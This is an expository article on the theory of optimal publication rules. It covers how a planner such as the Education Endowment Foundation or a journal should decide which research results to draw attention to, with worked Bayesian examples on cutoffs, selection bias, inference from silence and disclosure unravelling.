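# Optimal publication rules: how a planner who commissions research should choose which results to publish

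## The planner, the researcher and the audience

A publication rule is a policy for deciding which research results to show to the people who could use them. Journals apply such rules when they accept or reject papers, as do funders and government agencies when they decide which of the studies they commissioned to publicize. The theory of optimal publication rules uses economics to look for the rule that leads readers to make the best decisions. It takes into account that readers have limited attention, that some results would change what they do far more than others, and that researchers who want to be published respond to whatever rule they face.

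The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity in England that pays for trials of school programmes, regularly faces this choice. An independent team evaluates every project, and the foundation publishes each report in full whatever the outcome (*Process and people*). When its website had 60 evaluations, Jonathan Kay announced a shorter list of projects in *Promising projects* because school leaders "will rarely have the time or inclination" to read them all. By the time Amy Clark wrote *How we're identifying Promising Programmes and how they can help schools*, there were more than a hundred, and she described "information overload". Only about one in ten of the programmes with completed trials is on the current list, *Promising Programmes*. Clark writes that a programme must bring pupils at least one extra month of progress compared with a control group, at less than £310 per pupil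 for each extra month. Schools must have managed to run it as intended, and the trial must score at least three out of five on the foundation's scale of evidence security.

When the trial of a new reading programme comes back, the foundation has to decide whether to use some of the schools' attention on the result. In the theory, "publication" means drawing the audience's attention to a result, rather than putting the report online, which involves no real decision. *Which Findings Should Be Published?* (Frankel and Kasy, 2022) suggests the same reading for academic work, where a journal that everyone reads can get a finding noticed even though the paper would have been available somewhere anyway.

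### Who moves, and when

The planner sets the publication rule and wants the audience to decide well. In the school case the planner is the EEF; elsewhere it may be a medical journal or a government agency. The researcher carries out the study and bears its cost. The audience, here the head teachers, sees whatever the planner publishes, updates its beliefs and chooses an action. The action should fit an unknown quantity called the state, written θ, which for the reading programme is its average effect on pupils' test scores.

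The parties move in a fixed order:

1. The planner announces a publication rule, which gives the probability of publication for every possible result and study design.
2. The researcher, knowing the rule, does the study or decides against it.
3. If there is a study, the planner sees the result.
4. The planner publishes the result or withholds it.
5. The audience acts. If the planner has published nothing, the audience takes its default action, the one it would have taken on its existing beliefs.

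By step 4, a planner knows something it did not know at step 1 and may prefer a different rule, so it matters later whether the announcement binds it. The UK government reached step 4 with its Troubled Families programme, which it had set up to turn around the lives of 120,000 families. It commissioned an independent evaluation, due at the end of 2015, and the evaluators found no statistically significant change in the outcomes they measured. Rutter recounts in *Troubled Families takeaways* that the report came out only after delays and accusations of suppression.

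The EEF fits this scheme imperfectly. It pays its evaluators, so a trial goes ahead under contract whether or not the programme ends up on the list. The people with the most at stake in the publicity are probably those who developed the programme and applied for the trial. The theory more closely describes an academic who writes for journals, because she spends months of her own time on a study and also stands to gain if it is published.

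### Updating on a noisy estimate

Before the study, everyone holds the same belief about θ, called the prior. It is a normal distribution (a bell curve) whose mean is their best guess and whose variance, σ₀², measures how uncertain they are. The study then produces an estimate X, which equals θ plus a random error. The variance of that error, S², is called the sampling variance. It depends on the study's design and falls when the trial includes more pupils.

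One set of numbers serves for every calculation from here on.

| Quantity | Symbol | Value in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| State: the programme's true effect | θ | unknown |
| Prior mean: everyone's best guess before the study | – | 0 |
| Prior variance | σ₀² | 1 |
| Estimate: the study's result | X | varies |
| Sampling variance | S² | 1 |
| Audience's action | a | depends on its beliefs |
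| Publication cost, in units of the audience's loss | c | 0.5 |
| Research cost, as a share of what publication is worth to the researcher | k | 0.5 |

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, takes a simple form when the prior and the error are both normal. The new belief, called the posterior, is normal too. Its mean is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, and each of them counts in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by its variance. With a prior mean of 0 this works out as

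posterior mean = X·σ₀² / (S² + σ₀²)

posterior variance = S²·σ₀² / (S² + σ₀²)

Suppose the trial of the reading programme yields X = 2. The fraction σ₀²/(S² + σ₀²) is 1/(1 + 1), or one half, so the posterior mean is 1. The posterior variance is (1 × 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.5, half the prior variance.

The belief moves only halfway to the estimate of 2 because the programme may be unusually good, or the trial may have been lucky, perhaps because the pupils in the treatment group would have done well anyway. In the running example these two sources have the same variance, so the best guess is that each accounts for half of the estimate. With a smaller trial, the belief would move less. If S² were 4, it would move only one fifth of the way, and the same estimate would give a best guess of 0.4.

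Real trials give some idea of whether these numbers are sensible. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) collected 141 randomised trials, covering more than 1.2 million pupils, that the EEF and a comparable American funder had commissioned. The average effect was 0.06 standard deviations of pupils' scores, so a prior mean near zero is about right for the next programme. The average 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effects that a trial cannot comfortably rule out, was 0.30 wide, or five times the average effect. The paper also estimated that 68 percent of the variation among the trials' results came from real differences between programmes and the rest from sampling error. If we use that figure as a rough guide to the fraction in the formula, a reader would move about two thirds of the way to a typical estimate. The imaginary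 trial in the running example is a little noisier than a typical trial in this collection. *Experimental education research*, by Sims, Anders and colleagues, extended the comparison to EEF trials published up to 2025 and found no appreciable gain in precision.

An estimate can also differ from the quantity a head teacher cares about for reasons other than sampling error. The schools that volunteer for a trial may differ from hers, and as Sims and colleagues point out, the effect of a programme can vary a good deal from school to school. Frankel and Kasy allow for this by letting S² exceed the variance a study reports, so that it also covers doubts about whether the result applies outside the study. A huge trial in unrepresentative schools can therefore still have a large S².

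### Loss, and the price of attention

To compare publication rules, the planner needs a measure of how badly the audience decides. The standard choice is squared-error loss. If the audience takes action a and the true state is θ, it loses (a − θ)². Let a stand for how far a school shifts its teaching towards the programme, on a scale where 0 means carrying on as before and the ideal shift equals the true effect. Doubling the error quadruples the loss, and doing too much of a weak programme is as bad as doing too little of a strong one by the same amount. Kay similarly says of the EEF's list that knowing when to stop an ineffective programme can be as useful to a school as knowing when to start a good one.

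Under this measure, a result is valuable only for the decisions it improves. Frankel was open about this assumption when the American Economic Association interviewed him for *Publishing the most valuable findings* (2022), saying that if the goal is to make policy with the results, some results are more useful than others. Someone who values a complete scientific record will want a different measure and will probably reach a different rule.

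Under squared-error loss, the audience's best action is its posterior mean. If its belief has mean m and variance v, an action a carries an expected loss of

v + (a − m)²

and setting a = m removes the second term. With no study at all, the audience acts on the prior, chooses 0 and expects to lose 1, the prior variance. When the planner publishes X = 2, the audience chooses 1 and expects to lose 0.5.

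The planner can now work out what publication is worth for a result that it has already seen. Had it withheld X = 2, the audience would have stayed at 0. The planner, who knows that the best guess is now 1, would put the audience's expected loss at 0.5 + (0 − 1)² = 1.5. Publication brings that down to 0.5, a gain of 1. In general the gain is m², the squared distance between the posterior mean and the default action of 0. (Part of the loss, the 0.5 that comes from the noise in the trial, remains whatever the planner does.)

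The benefit of publishing a result is a square, so it is never negative, and it is zero when the estimate equals the prior mean. If attention were unlimited, the planner should therefore publish everything. Frankel and Kasy write that without constraints they would publish every result, or better still all the raw data.

Reading published results takes attention, which the theory represents with a publication cost c that the planner adds to the audience's loss each time it publishes. This cost may be readers' time, since a head teacher who reads about the reading programme has less time for the report on mathematics tutoring. Or it may stand in for a fixed number of slots. Frankel and Kasy cite an acceptance rate below 6 percent at the top economics journals, and for such a journal c is the value of the best paper it must reject to make room. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but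 c would be hard to measure in practice because it depends on everything else competing for the same readers.

In the running example, the cost of publishing, c, is 0.5, half the loss the audience expects if it acts on the prior alone. Publishing X = 2 gains 1, so it is worthwhile. Publishing X = 1 would move the posterior mean to 0.5 and gain only 0.25, so the planner would do better not to publish it.

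With these numbers, a planner who publishes every result does no better on average than one who never publishes. Before the study, X has a variance of σ₀² + S² = 2, because both the true effect and the error are uncertain. The posterior mean m is half of X, so its variance is a quarter as large, 0.5. Since m averages zero, the gain m² also averages 0.5, which equals the cost of publishing. Any benefit from the research therefore has to come from choosing which results to publish.

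### Two questions

The planner therefore has to decide which results are worth the audience's attention. If it simply received studies, that would be its only problem, and it could solve it by comparing the gain from publishing each result with c.

The planner must also consider whether the research will be done at all under the rule it has announced. The EEF has been spending around £500,000 on each trial, according to Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, and an academic without such a contract gives up time, effort and other projects. The research cost k measures what she gives up as a share of what a publication is worth to her. At k = 0.5, she will do the study only if she has at least an even chance of getting it published. A rule that selects the most valuable results may offer her less than that, in which case she will not do the study.

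Worries about selective publication predate this framework. Sterling's *Publication Decisions and their Possible Effects on Inferences* (1959) cited evidence that journals in some fields did not publish studies without statistically significant results. Other researchers, unaware of the failures, might then repeat the same study until one of them got a significant result by luck, and journals would publish that one. At the usual 5 percent significance level, fourteen independent trials of a useless treatment have a more than even chance of producing at least one significant result. Since researchers seldom repeated published studies to check them, Sterling feared that a substantial part of such a literature could be false.

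The statistician Abraham Wald provided the tools for comparing publication rules with his 1950 decision theory, which judged statistical procedures by the expected loss from the decisions they lead to. Frankel and Kasy applied that approach to journals and argued against a rule that ignores results, the remedy that Sterling's worry seems to call for. They deliberately left the researcher's motives out of their main model, in which a study arrives with a fixed probability whatever the journal does.

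Jagadeesan and Viviano (2025), in *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind*, add those motives to the model. They keep the normal prior, the squared-error loss and the cost of attention, but their researcher weighs her chance of publication against the cost of the study. They quote the economist Edward Glaeser's complaint that his colleagues apply incentive theory to everyone else while assuming that "social scientists are saintly automatons". In their model, the publication rule both selects which results to publish and determines the researcher's reward.

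## Which results to publish when the study already exists

If the planner will receive finished trials whatever rule it announces, it should publish each result whose gain to the audience is at least c. This is the ex post optimal rule, which the planner applies after seeing the result. Frankel and Kasy express it as a cutoff for the estimate and call it "interim optimal", because the planner has seen the result but the audience has not. Jagadeesan and Viviano summarize it as publishing the most surprising results, and add that it holds only if one ignores the researcher's incentives.

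### From beliefs to a cutoff

Write μ₀ for the prior mean, since it need not be zero. Publishing an estimate X moves the audience's action a fraction σ₀²/(S² + σ₀²) of the way from μ₀ to X. The gain is the square of that move, and it reaches c when the move itself reaches √c. Dividing both sides by the fraction turns this into a condition on the estimate:

publish if |X − μ₀| ≥ (1 + S²/σ₀²) · √c

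In the running example, √0.5 is 0.71 and the bracket is 2, so the cutoff is 1.41. An estimate of 1.5 would move the schools' best guess to 0.75, for a gain of 0.56, so the planner should publish it. An estimate of 1.4 would move it to 0.7, for a gain of 0.49, so the planner should withhold it. The rule is symmetric. An estimate of −2 suggests that the programme does harm, and schools that already teach somewhat in that style gain as much by moving away from it as they would by moving towards it after an estimate of 2.

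The posterior mean is normally distributed with a variance of 0.5, so its standard deviation is 0.71, the same as the cutoff √c. The planner therefore publishes when the posterior mean is at least one standard deviation from the prior mean, which happens 32 percent of the time.

The expected gain depends on z, the posterior mean divided by its own standard deviation. Publishing a result gains 0.5z² − 0.5 after subtracting the attention it takes up, so the planner publishes only when z is above 1 or below −1. For a standard normal variable, values in that range contribute 0.80 to the average of z² and occur with probability 0.32. The expected gain is therefore half of 0.80 − 0.32, or 0.24. This lowers the total expected loss, including attention, from 1 to 0.76, whereas publishing everything would leave it at 1. The rule publishes almost a third of the results, which provide 80 percent of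 what the audience could have learned (0.40 out of 0.50) and take up 0.16 of attention instead of 0.50.

Larger trials face a lower cutoff. The table keeps the prior variance at 1 and the publication cost at 0.5.

| Sampling variance S² | Cutoff for the estimate | Chance of publication | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
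| 4 | 3.54 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

Even an almost perfect trial has slightly less than a 50% chance of being published, because the true effects of many programmes are close to what everyone expected.

Confidence in the prior, by contrast, raises the cutoff. If earlier research had already reduced the prior variance to 0.25, a trial with a sampling variance of 1 would need an estimate of at least 3.54 to be published. Frankel said in an interview with the AEA that a paper contradicting a well-supported consensus has to justify itself.

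### Yes-or-no decisions

Many audiences face a yes-or-no choice. A school may have to decide whether to buy the reading programme, and the AEA interview contrasts setting a tax rate, which can be too high or too low, with passing a law. Suppose the school gains θ if it adopts the programme and nothing if it does not, where θ is now the programme's benefit minus all its costs. The school adopts if its best guess of θ is above zero, so if its prior mean is zero or below, it does not adopt by default.

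A disappointing result is then worth nothing to the school, which was not going to adopt anyway. An encouraging one is worth the posterior mean itself, the expected benefit of switching. So the planner should publish if the posterior mean is at least c, which means

publish if X ≥ (1 + S²/σ₀²) · c − (S²/σ₀²) · μ₀

With the same numbers as before, the cutoff is 2 × 0.5 − 0 = 1. The planner publishes 24 percent of results and expects a net gain of 0.10, while publishing everything would produce a net loss of 0.22. The publication cost of 0.5 is now in units of the programme's effect, so these gains are not directly comparable with those under squared-error loss.

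Andrews and Kasy (2017) had already derived this one-sided rule in an appendix to *Identification of and correction for publication bias*. They asked whether selective publication might be a good idea for a journal whose readers choose policies to reduce poverty. If the average untested policy does no good, readers will try only policies that the journal reports as successes, and the journal should publish a study when the expected effect exceeds the publication cost. They noted that the cutoff should vary with the cost of carrying out a policy and the number of people it would reach, so there is no reason for it to match a conventional significance level.

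*Of Forking Paths and Tied Hands* (Kasy 2021) gives a medical example. Most new therapies fail in trials, no doctor would use an untested one, and no doctor can read hundreds of studies a month. Telling doctors about the few successes therefore helps patients most. The EEF's list of promising programmes contains only successes, which makes sense for the same reason if most schools are not using the programmes the EEF tests.

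When a programme is already in most classrooms, schools will continue it by default. Good results would not change that, so the planner should publish only results bad enough to make schools stop.

Scepticism about a programme also affects publication differently for the two kinds of decision. Suppose the trial yields X = 1.2. If the prior mean is 0, the planner withholds this result from an audience that adjusts by degrees, since 1.2 is below 1.41, but publishes it to an audience with a yes-or-no choice, since 1.2 is above 1. Now let the prior mean be −1, so that everyone expects the programme to do harm. The posterior mean is 0.1. An audience that adjusts by degrees moves from −1 to 0.1, a gain of 1.1² = 1.21, so the planner should publish. The school with a yes-or-no choice would switch to adopting, but its expected benefit of 0.1 is less than the cost of its attention, so the planner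 should withhold the result.

### Why extreme results win in general

For any decision, the benefit of publishing is the expected payoff from the best action under the audience's updated belief, minus the expected payoff from the default action under the same belief. In *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, Frankel and Kamenica (2019) study measures of information that equal the value of news in some decision problem. They prove that the expected amount of information equals the expected reduction in uncertainty whenever both come from the same problem. In the running example, both equal 0.5.

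Frankel and Kasy's Theorem 1 covers every decision in which higher states call for higher actions. This property, called supermodularity, requires that raising the action never brings less benefit at a higher state than at a lower one. Decisions with squared-error loss have this property, and so do yes-or-no choices. For any such decision and any given sampling variance, the planner should withhold estimates within a certain interval and publish all others. The interval may be empty, cover every possible estimate, or extend without limit in one direction, as it does when the choice is yes or no.

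A higher estimate makes every high value of the state more likely, so it shifts the whole belief upwards. Under supermodularity, this shift can only increase the advantage of a high action over a lower one. So if the planner would publish an estimate because it moves the audience from its default to a higher action, the planner should also publish any higher estimate. After the higher estimate, the same move would be worth at least as much, and the audience might find a still better action. The same argument applies below the default, with the directions reversed.

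The theorem fails if some action is best only in intermediate states. For example, a school may be deciding whether to run its own pilot, which is worthwhile only when the true effect is close to the point where the programme covers its costs. A moderate estimate may then be the one that changes the school's decision.

Editors outside science seem to select in a similar way. Armona, Gentzkow and colleagues, in *Supplemental Appendix for What is Newsworthy?*, model a broadcaster that reports an event when the viewers' loss from acting on their prior beliefs exceeds the value of the airtime. They compared the model with evening news coverage of the stock market, unemployment, rainfall and military casualties on the three big American networks from 1968 to 2013. The networks were more likely to report on the stock market after large moves. They also seemed to favour bad news about unemployment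 over good, but much of that apparent bias disappeared once the researchers allowed for how surprising each figure was. The networks may not have been trying to help viewers decide, since a network that wanted an audience might choose the same stories. Still, the results suggest that heavy coverage of surprises is poor evidence of bias on its own.

### How the rule differs from a significance test

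Under squared-error loss, the rule resembles a two-sided significance test, which checks whether an estimate is too far from zero in either direction to be plausibly due to chance. The usual measure is the t-statistic, the distance between the estimate and a reference value divided by the standard error S, which is the square root of the sampling variance. Researchers conventionally call a result significant at the 5 percent level if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Andrews and Kasy estimated from repeated experiments in economics and psychology that significant results were over 30 times more likely to be published than insignificant ones.

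The optimal rule measures surprise from the prior mean, which is zero in the running example only by assumption. If everyone instead expected an effect of 2, a trial with a standard error of 1 that yielded exactly 2 would be significant but would leave every school doing what it was already doing. An estimate of 0 would be insignificant by the usual test but well worth publishing, because it would halve the schools' best guess. Frankel and Kasy define a null result as one that leaves the audience's action unchanged, whatever its distance from zero. Their planner should never publish such a result, although that conclusion weakens when later studies are expected. Kasy also notes that very few effects in the social and life sciences are exactly zero, so a large enough trial will almost always reject the hypothesis of a zero effect.

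The cutoff also depends on weighing the benefit of publishing a result against the attention it takes from readers, so a planner whose readers are busier should set it higher. In the running example, a planner who used the 1.96 threshold would publish 17 percent of results instead of 32 percent and would gain 0.21 instead of 0.24, a loss of about an eighth. With a much larger trial, whose standard error was 0.1, the 1.96 threshold would be too low instead of too high. The planner would publish 85 percent of results, many of them too close to zero to matter, and would gain 0.57 instead of 0.67.

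That difference between trials of different sizes becomes clearer if we hold the t-statistic fixed. Measured from the prior mean, the cutoff for the t-statistic is

(1/S + S/σ₀²) · √c

which is lowest when S equals σ₀, the standard deviation of the prior, and rises without limit as the trial becomes either very precise or very noisy. Frankel and Kasy illustrate this with a t-statistic of 4, a highly significant result by any usual standard, when the prior mean is 0 and the prior variance is 1. The estimate must then be four times the standard error, and the posterior mean is 4S/(1 + S²).

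| Standard error S | Estimate X | Posterior mean | Gain from publishing | Publish at c = 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.16 | no |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.89 | yes |
| 1 | 4 | 2.00 | 4.00 | yes |
| 4 | 16 | 0.94 | 0.89 | yes |
| 10 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.16 | no |

In the first row, the trial is so precise that readers believe it almost completely, but the effect it finds is small. In the last row, the estimate is very large, but the trial is so noisy that readers give it only about one percent of the weight. At a fixed level of significance, a study of middling precision therefore meets the bar for publication most easily.

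### Estimates too large to believe

A reader who sees an estimate of 16 will probably suspect a mistake. The rule as it stands already discounts noise that the planner knows about, through S², but the planner may not know how good the study is. Someone may have made a coding error, or chosen a comparison group that was never comparable. Frankel and Kasy (2020), in their *Online Appendix*, take up the case in which neither planner nor audience can observe S. With a prior mean of 0, the posterior mean becomes

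X · (the average of σ₀²/(S² + σ₀²), given X)

and the average now depends on X, because a very large estimate is itself a sign that S was large. If people think that hidden noise could be very large, the average can fall faster than X rises. The best guess then climbs with the estimate for a while, turns round and goes back towards zero.

Suppose that, in the running example, one trial in ten has a corrupted data file, so its estimate is pure noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 25, and nobody can tell which trials these are. If the estimate is 3, the chance that the trial is sound is 80 percent and the best guess is 1.20. If the estimate is 4, the chance falls to 45 percent and the best guess to 0.89. If the estimate is 5, the chance is only 9 percent, the best guess is 0.23, and publishing would gain just 0.05. The planner should publish estimates between about 1.5 and 4.25 in absolute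 value and withhold the rest. Roughly 4 percent of trials would exceed the upper limit, and more than nine in ten of those would be corrupted.

The objection is correct about estimates, and Theorem 1 no longer holds in its simple form, because a higher estimate no longer means a higher belief. But Frankel and Kasy's underlying rule, to publish the results that lead to extreme beliefs, still applies, since an estimate that everyone dismisses does not lead to one. Kasy reaches the same conclusion with the example of a very minor intervention that seems to bring major health benefits. A flawed study is a more likely explanation than a miracle cure, and only results of intermediate size are both surprising and credible.

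There is some evidence that people do reason like this when money is at stake. *Price Adjustment to News with Uncertain Precision* studies how the prices of American government bond futures react within the day to employment figures. Traders seldom know how precise a figure is, and in the paper's model they judge its precision partly from the size of the surprise. Price movements confirmed the model's prediction that reactions need not grow in proportion to the surprise. Journals have an advantage over those traders because editors and referees can examine a study before they decide whether to publish it. Frankel and Kasy point out that when editors and referees can judge quality better than readers, publication also certifies that the study passed their examination.

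### Why the planner needs no commitment

The calculations so far have assumed a naive audience, which keeps its prior belief when nothing is published, so its default action is fixed. A more alert audience knows that the planner withholds some results, and it may infer something when nothing is published. Its default action then depends on the publication rule, so a planner who sets the rule in advance also influences what the audience infers from non-publication. One might expect the planner to announce a rule with this effect in mind and then be tempted to depart from it once a particular result arrived.

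Frankel and Kasy's Lemma 1 shows that, when the planner and audience share one goal, a planner who chooses only the publication rule does as well as one who also chooses the default action. Under any publication rule, the default action matters only when nothing is published. An alert audience then chooses the action that is best on average given that nothing was published. The planner would choose the same action because it is minimising the same loss.

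In the best pair of publication rule and default action, the rule must be the best one for that action, because otherwise the planner could keep the action and do better by changing the rule. With the default action fixed, the planner can decide separately for each possible result, and the best choice is to publish it when the benefit exceeds the cost. The rule that is best before the result is known is therefore still best afterwards, so the planner has no reason to depart from it.

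With a normal prior, the cutoff of 1.41 is right for both kinds of audience. If the schools know that a trial has taken place and choose −0.5 when no result is published, the planner's best reply is to withhold any result that would put the posterior mean between −1.21 and 0.21. Posterior means near 0 are more likely than those near −1.21, so the average over the withheld results is −0.36. Schools that understood this would raise their default action from −0.5, the planner would adjust its cutoffs in response, and both would keep adjusting until the default action returned to 0. Frankel and Kasy prove that no other default action is stable whenever the posterior mean has a single-peaked distribution that is symmetric around the prior mean.

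When the decision is yes or no, more than one publication convention can sustain itself, and one can be worse than another. Suppose the prior mean is −0.1 and the schools again know about the trial. They might adopt the programme only if the planner reports a success, or they might adopt it unless the planner reports a failure. Under the second convention, the planner publishes only failures, and the posterior mean averages 0.24 when nothing is published. Schools are then right to adopt, and the planner has no reason to publish successes to schools that will adopt anyway. Yet this convention is worth 0.03 to schools, against 0.08 for the first. Frankel and Kasy acknowledge that such inferior outcomes can exist when a planner cannot commit itself. An announcement helps by telling schools which convention to expect, but it doesn't have to be binding, because the planner will want to follow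 the better convention in any case.

These results assume that the planner counts the full benefit to the audience and the full cost of its attention, and that the publication rule does not affect the supply of studies. Frankel and Kasy state in the online appendix that a journal in this position does not need to commit to a rule in advance, but must do so once researchers decide for themselves whether a study is worth doing.

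## What the audience infers from results and from silence

When the planner publishes nothing about the reading programme, a head teacher cannot tell whether nobody ran a trial or the planner has a result but judged it not worth the teacher's time. An alert audience weighs these two possibilities, while a naive one keeps its prior belief. With a normal prior, the best cutoffs are the same for both audiences, but their beliefs after silence differ and can lead to different decisions later.

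### Beliefs after silence

Let q be the chance that someone ran a trial, whatever the programme's true effect. If that effect is θ, the audience hears nothing with probability 1 − q·P(published | θ). Bayes' rule reweights each possible effect by how likely it makes silence:

belief in θ after silence = prior belief in θ × [1 − q·P(published | θ)] / [1 − q·P(published)]

The denominator is the overall chance of silence.

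Under the two-sided rule for schools that adjust by degrees, the planner publishes estimates at least 1.41 away from zero. A trial produces such an estimate 16 percent of the time if the programme has no effect and 72 percent of the time if the true effect is 2. When schools know that a trial took place (q = 1) but see no result, they therefore consider an effect of 0 about a quarter more likely than before and an effect of 2 less than half as likely. The mean of their beliefs stays at 0, because the rule treats positive and negative estimates alike, but the variance falls from 1 to 0.65. A variance of 0.5 would remain even if schools had seen the estimate, and the other 0.15 comes from not knowing which estimate between -1.41 and 1.41 the trial produced.

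Under the one-sided rule for a yes-or-no decision, the planner publishes only estimates of 1 or more, so silence lowers the audience's best guess of the effect. The guess drops from 0 to −0.29 if a trial certainly took place, and to −0.12 if there was only an even chance of one.

| Rule | q | Chance of silence | Mean after silence | Variance after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided, cutoff 1.41 | 1 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.65 |
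| Two-sided, cutoff 1.41 | 0.5 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.86 |
| One-sided, cutoff 1 | 1 | 0.76 | −0.29 | 0.77 |
| One-sided, cutoff 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 | −0.12 | 0.92 |

Schools learn more from silence when the trial was large. With a sampling variance of 0.01, the two-sided cutoff is 0.71, and silence about a trial that everyone knew of would cut the variance of schools' beliefs about the effect to 0.17. They could then be fairly sure that the effect was small.

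As q falls towards zero, the belief after silence approaches the prior. Frankel and Kasy therefore offer a second interpretation of the naive audience, as a perfectly rational audience that had no reason to expect a study on the topic.

For the decision at hand, the naive audience does no worse in either example, since it takes the same action as an alert one. But it can go wrong when it uses the same belief for something else, such as interpreting new evidence. Suppose the planner follows the one-sided rule and publishes nothing about a trial that took place. A head teacher then hears that a neighbouring school ran its own pilot, as noisy as the trial, and got an estimate of 0.3. If she is naive, she moves her best guess halfway from 0 to 0.3, to 0.15, and adopts the programme. If she had taken the silence into account, her best guess would be −0.02 and she would not adopt it.

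### What selection does to published estimates

Selection also affects what readers can conclude from the results they do see. Suppose that the programme's true effect is 1 and the planner follows the two-sided rule. It publishes about 35 percent of trials of such a programme, and the average published estimate is 1.99, twice the truth. For normally distributed estimates the size of this bias has a simple expression, which follows from an identity that Frankel and Kasy call Tweedie's formula:

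average published estimate − θ = S² × (slope of P(published | θ) in θ) / P(published | θ)

Published estimates overstate an effect on average whenever a slightly larger effect would have had a better chance of publication. At θ = 1, the probability of publication is 0.35 and its slope in θ is 0.34, which gives a bias of 0.99.

The formula explains most of Frankel and Kasy's Theorem 2. Call a rule non-selective if the chance of publication may depend on a study's standard error but not on its estimate. The theorem lists several things that readers might want, and shows that each of them holds only if the rule is non-selective:

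- Published estimates are unbiased, whatever the true effect.
- The chance of publication, for a study of given precision, does not depend on the true effect.
- An audience that keeps its prior after silence is right to do so, however precise or noisy the studies tend to be.
- Conventional confidence intervals contain the truth at least as often as they should.

It is easy to see that a non-selective rule delivers all four. The converse is less obvious. If the bias is zero at every θ, the slope in the formula must be zero everywhere, so the chance of publication cannot vary with the true effect. If it cannot vary, the formula for beliefs after silence returns the prior. What remains is to show that a chance of publication that is constant in θ forces the rule itself to ignore X. Changing θ slides the bell curve of possible estimates along the rule, and the chance of publication is the rule's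 average under that curve. For normal curves, no rule that varies with X can have the same average wherever the curve sits. (Statisticians call this property completeness.)

The statement about confidence intervals assumes that the planner withholds estimates inside some interval and publishes those outside it, as the rules in the previous section do. In the running example, the usual 95 percent interval runs from 1.96 below the estimate to 1.96 above. Under the two-sided rule, only 68 percent of published intervals contain the true effect when it is 0, and about 96 percent do when it is 2. Frankel and Kasy show that some selective rules of other shapes keep the coverage exactly right, so correct coverage alone does not prove that a journal ignores results when choosing what to publish.

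Selective publication does not mislead a reader who applies Bayes' rule to the single published estimate. Once she knows X, the planner's decision to publish it tells her nothing more about θ. If the estimate is 2, her best guess is 1, whether the planner publishes everything or only surprising results. The positive estimates that pass the two-sided rule average 2.16, and the true effects behind them average 1.08, so a reader who halves each estimate is right on average. Selection bias hurts readers who take estimates at face value, including researchers who pool published estimates without correcting for it.

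Her calculation is correct only if no other trial of the same programme went unpublished. If she sees one success out of Sterling's fourteen trials of a useless treatment, halving the estimate is not nearly enough. She needs to know how many trials there were, and under a selective rule she cannot find out. Under a non-selective rule she can ignore the unpublished trials, because they do not differ systematically from the ones she has seen. Frankel and Kasy describe the audience that benefits from a non-selective rule as "partially sophisticated", meaning that it knows studies go unpublished but not how many there are or how precise they are, and so cannot correct the distortion itself.

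### The best rule that ignores results

A planner who wants these guarantees can still choose among designs. Before the result is known, a trial with sampling variance S² is expected to reduce the audience's squared-error loss from the prior variance to the posterior variance:

σ₀² − S²σ₀²/(S² + σ₀²) = σ₀⁴/(S² + σ₀²)

The planner should publish if this is at least c. Rearranging gives S² ≤ σ₀²(σ₀²/c − 1), or

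publish if S ≤ σ₀ · √(σ₀²/c − 1)

and if c exceeds σ₀², it should publish nothing. This is the cutoff that Frankel and Kasy state, although the footnote in which they derive it drops the minus sign from the posterior loss. Their Proposition 3 covers any decision problem: the best non-selective rule always publishes studies with a standard error below some threshold, because a more precise study of the same quantity is worth at least as much to every decision-maker.

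In the running example, the trial of the reading programme is exactly at the threshold of 1, which is why publishing every such trial and publishing none came out equal earlier. The next table compares the best non-selective rule with the ex post optimal rule for schools that adjust by degrees.

| Sampling variance S² | Expected reduction in loss from publishing | Best non-selective rule | Its net gain | Net gain of the ex post optimal rule |
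|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | publish | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | publish | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | indifferent | 0 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.20 | withhold | 0 | 0.04 |

The planner loses the most by ignoring the result, 0.24, when the design alone leaves it undecided about publishing. If the trial is very precise, the planner would publish about half of the results anyway, and the ones it would rather have withheld take up only a little more attention than they are worth. If the trial is very noisy, the planner would publish few results, so it loses little by publishing none.

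Each rule also leads the planner to publish some results that the other would not. If a trial's estimate is exactly zero with a standard error of 0.1, the non-selective planner publishes it and the ex post planner does not. The reverse is true if the estimate is 5 with a standard error of 2.

The non-selective rule looks worse when the decision is yes-or-no. With a prior mean of 0 and a publication cost of 0.5, even a perfect trial would bring a school an expected benefit of only 0.40, because half the time it would confirm the decision not to adopt. A planner limited to non-selective rules would therefore publish nothing, whereas publishing only successes gains 0.10. At these numbers, no single rule both keeps published estimates unbiased and lets schools learn which programmes work.

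### When silence unravels

So far, the holder of the result has wanted the audience to decide well. Economists have mostly studied silence when the holder wants a particular reaction. In the early 1980s, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that such a holder may be unable to hide anything if she cannot falsify the evidence and the audience knows she has it.

Suppose the developer of the reading programme holds the result and wants schools to use the programme as much as possible. Schools know that the trial took place and at first expect her to publish only estimates of 1 or more, so they take silence to mean an effect of −0.29. If her estimate is 0, she does better to publish it, since schools would then put the effect at 0. The same is true of any estimate above −0.58. Once schools realize this, they take silence to mean an estimate below −0.58, and their best guess of the effect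 falls to −0.76. She then does better to publish estimates down to −1.52, which lowers schools' best guess after silence to −1.12, and so on without end. Economists call this process unravelling. It leads schools to treat silence as the worst possible news, so developers publish any result that is better than that.

Later work found two conditions under which the process stops early. One is that disclosure is costly, as Boyan Jovanovic (1982) and Robert Verrecchia (1983) assumed. If publishing costs the developer as much as a 0.5 fall in the schools' best guess of the effect would, she publishes estimates above −0.38 and withholds the rest. When she publishes nothing, the schools' best guess is −0.69. A developer whose estimate would move that guess to −0.4 stays silent, because the gain of 0.29 is less than the cost of 0.5.

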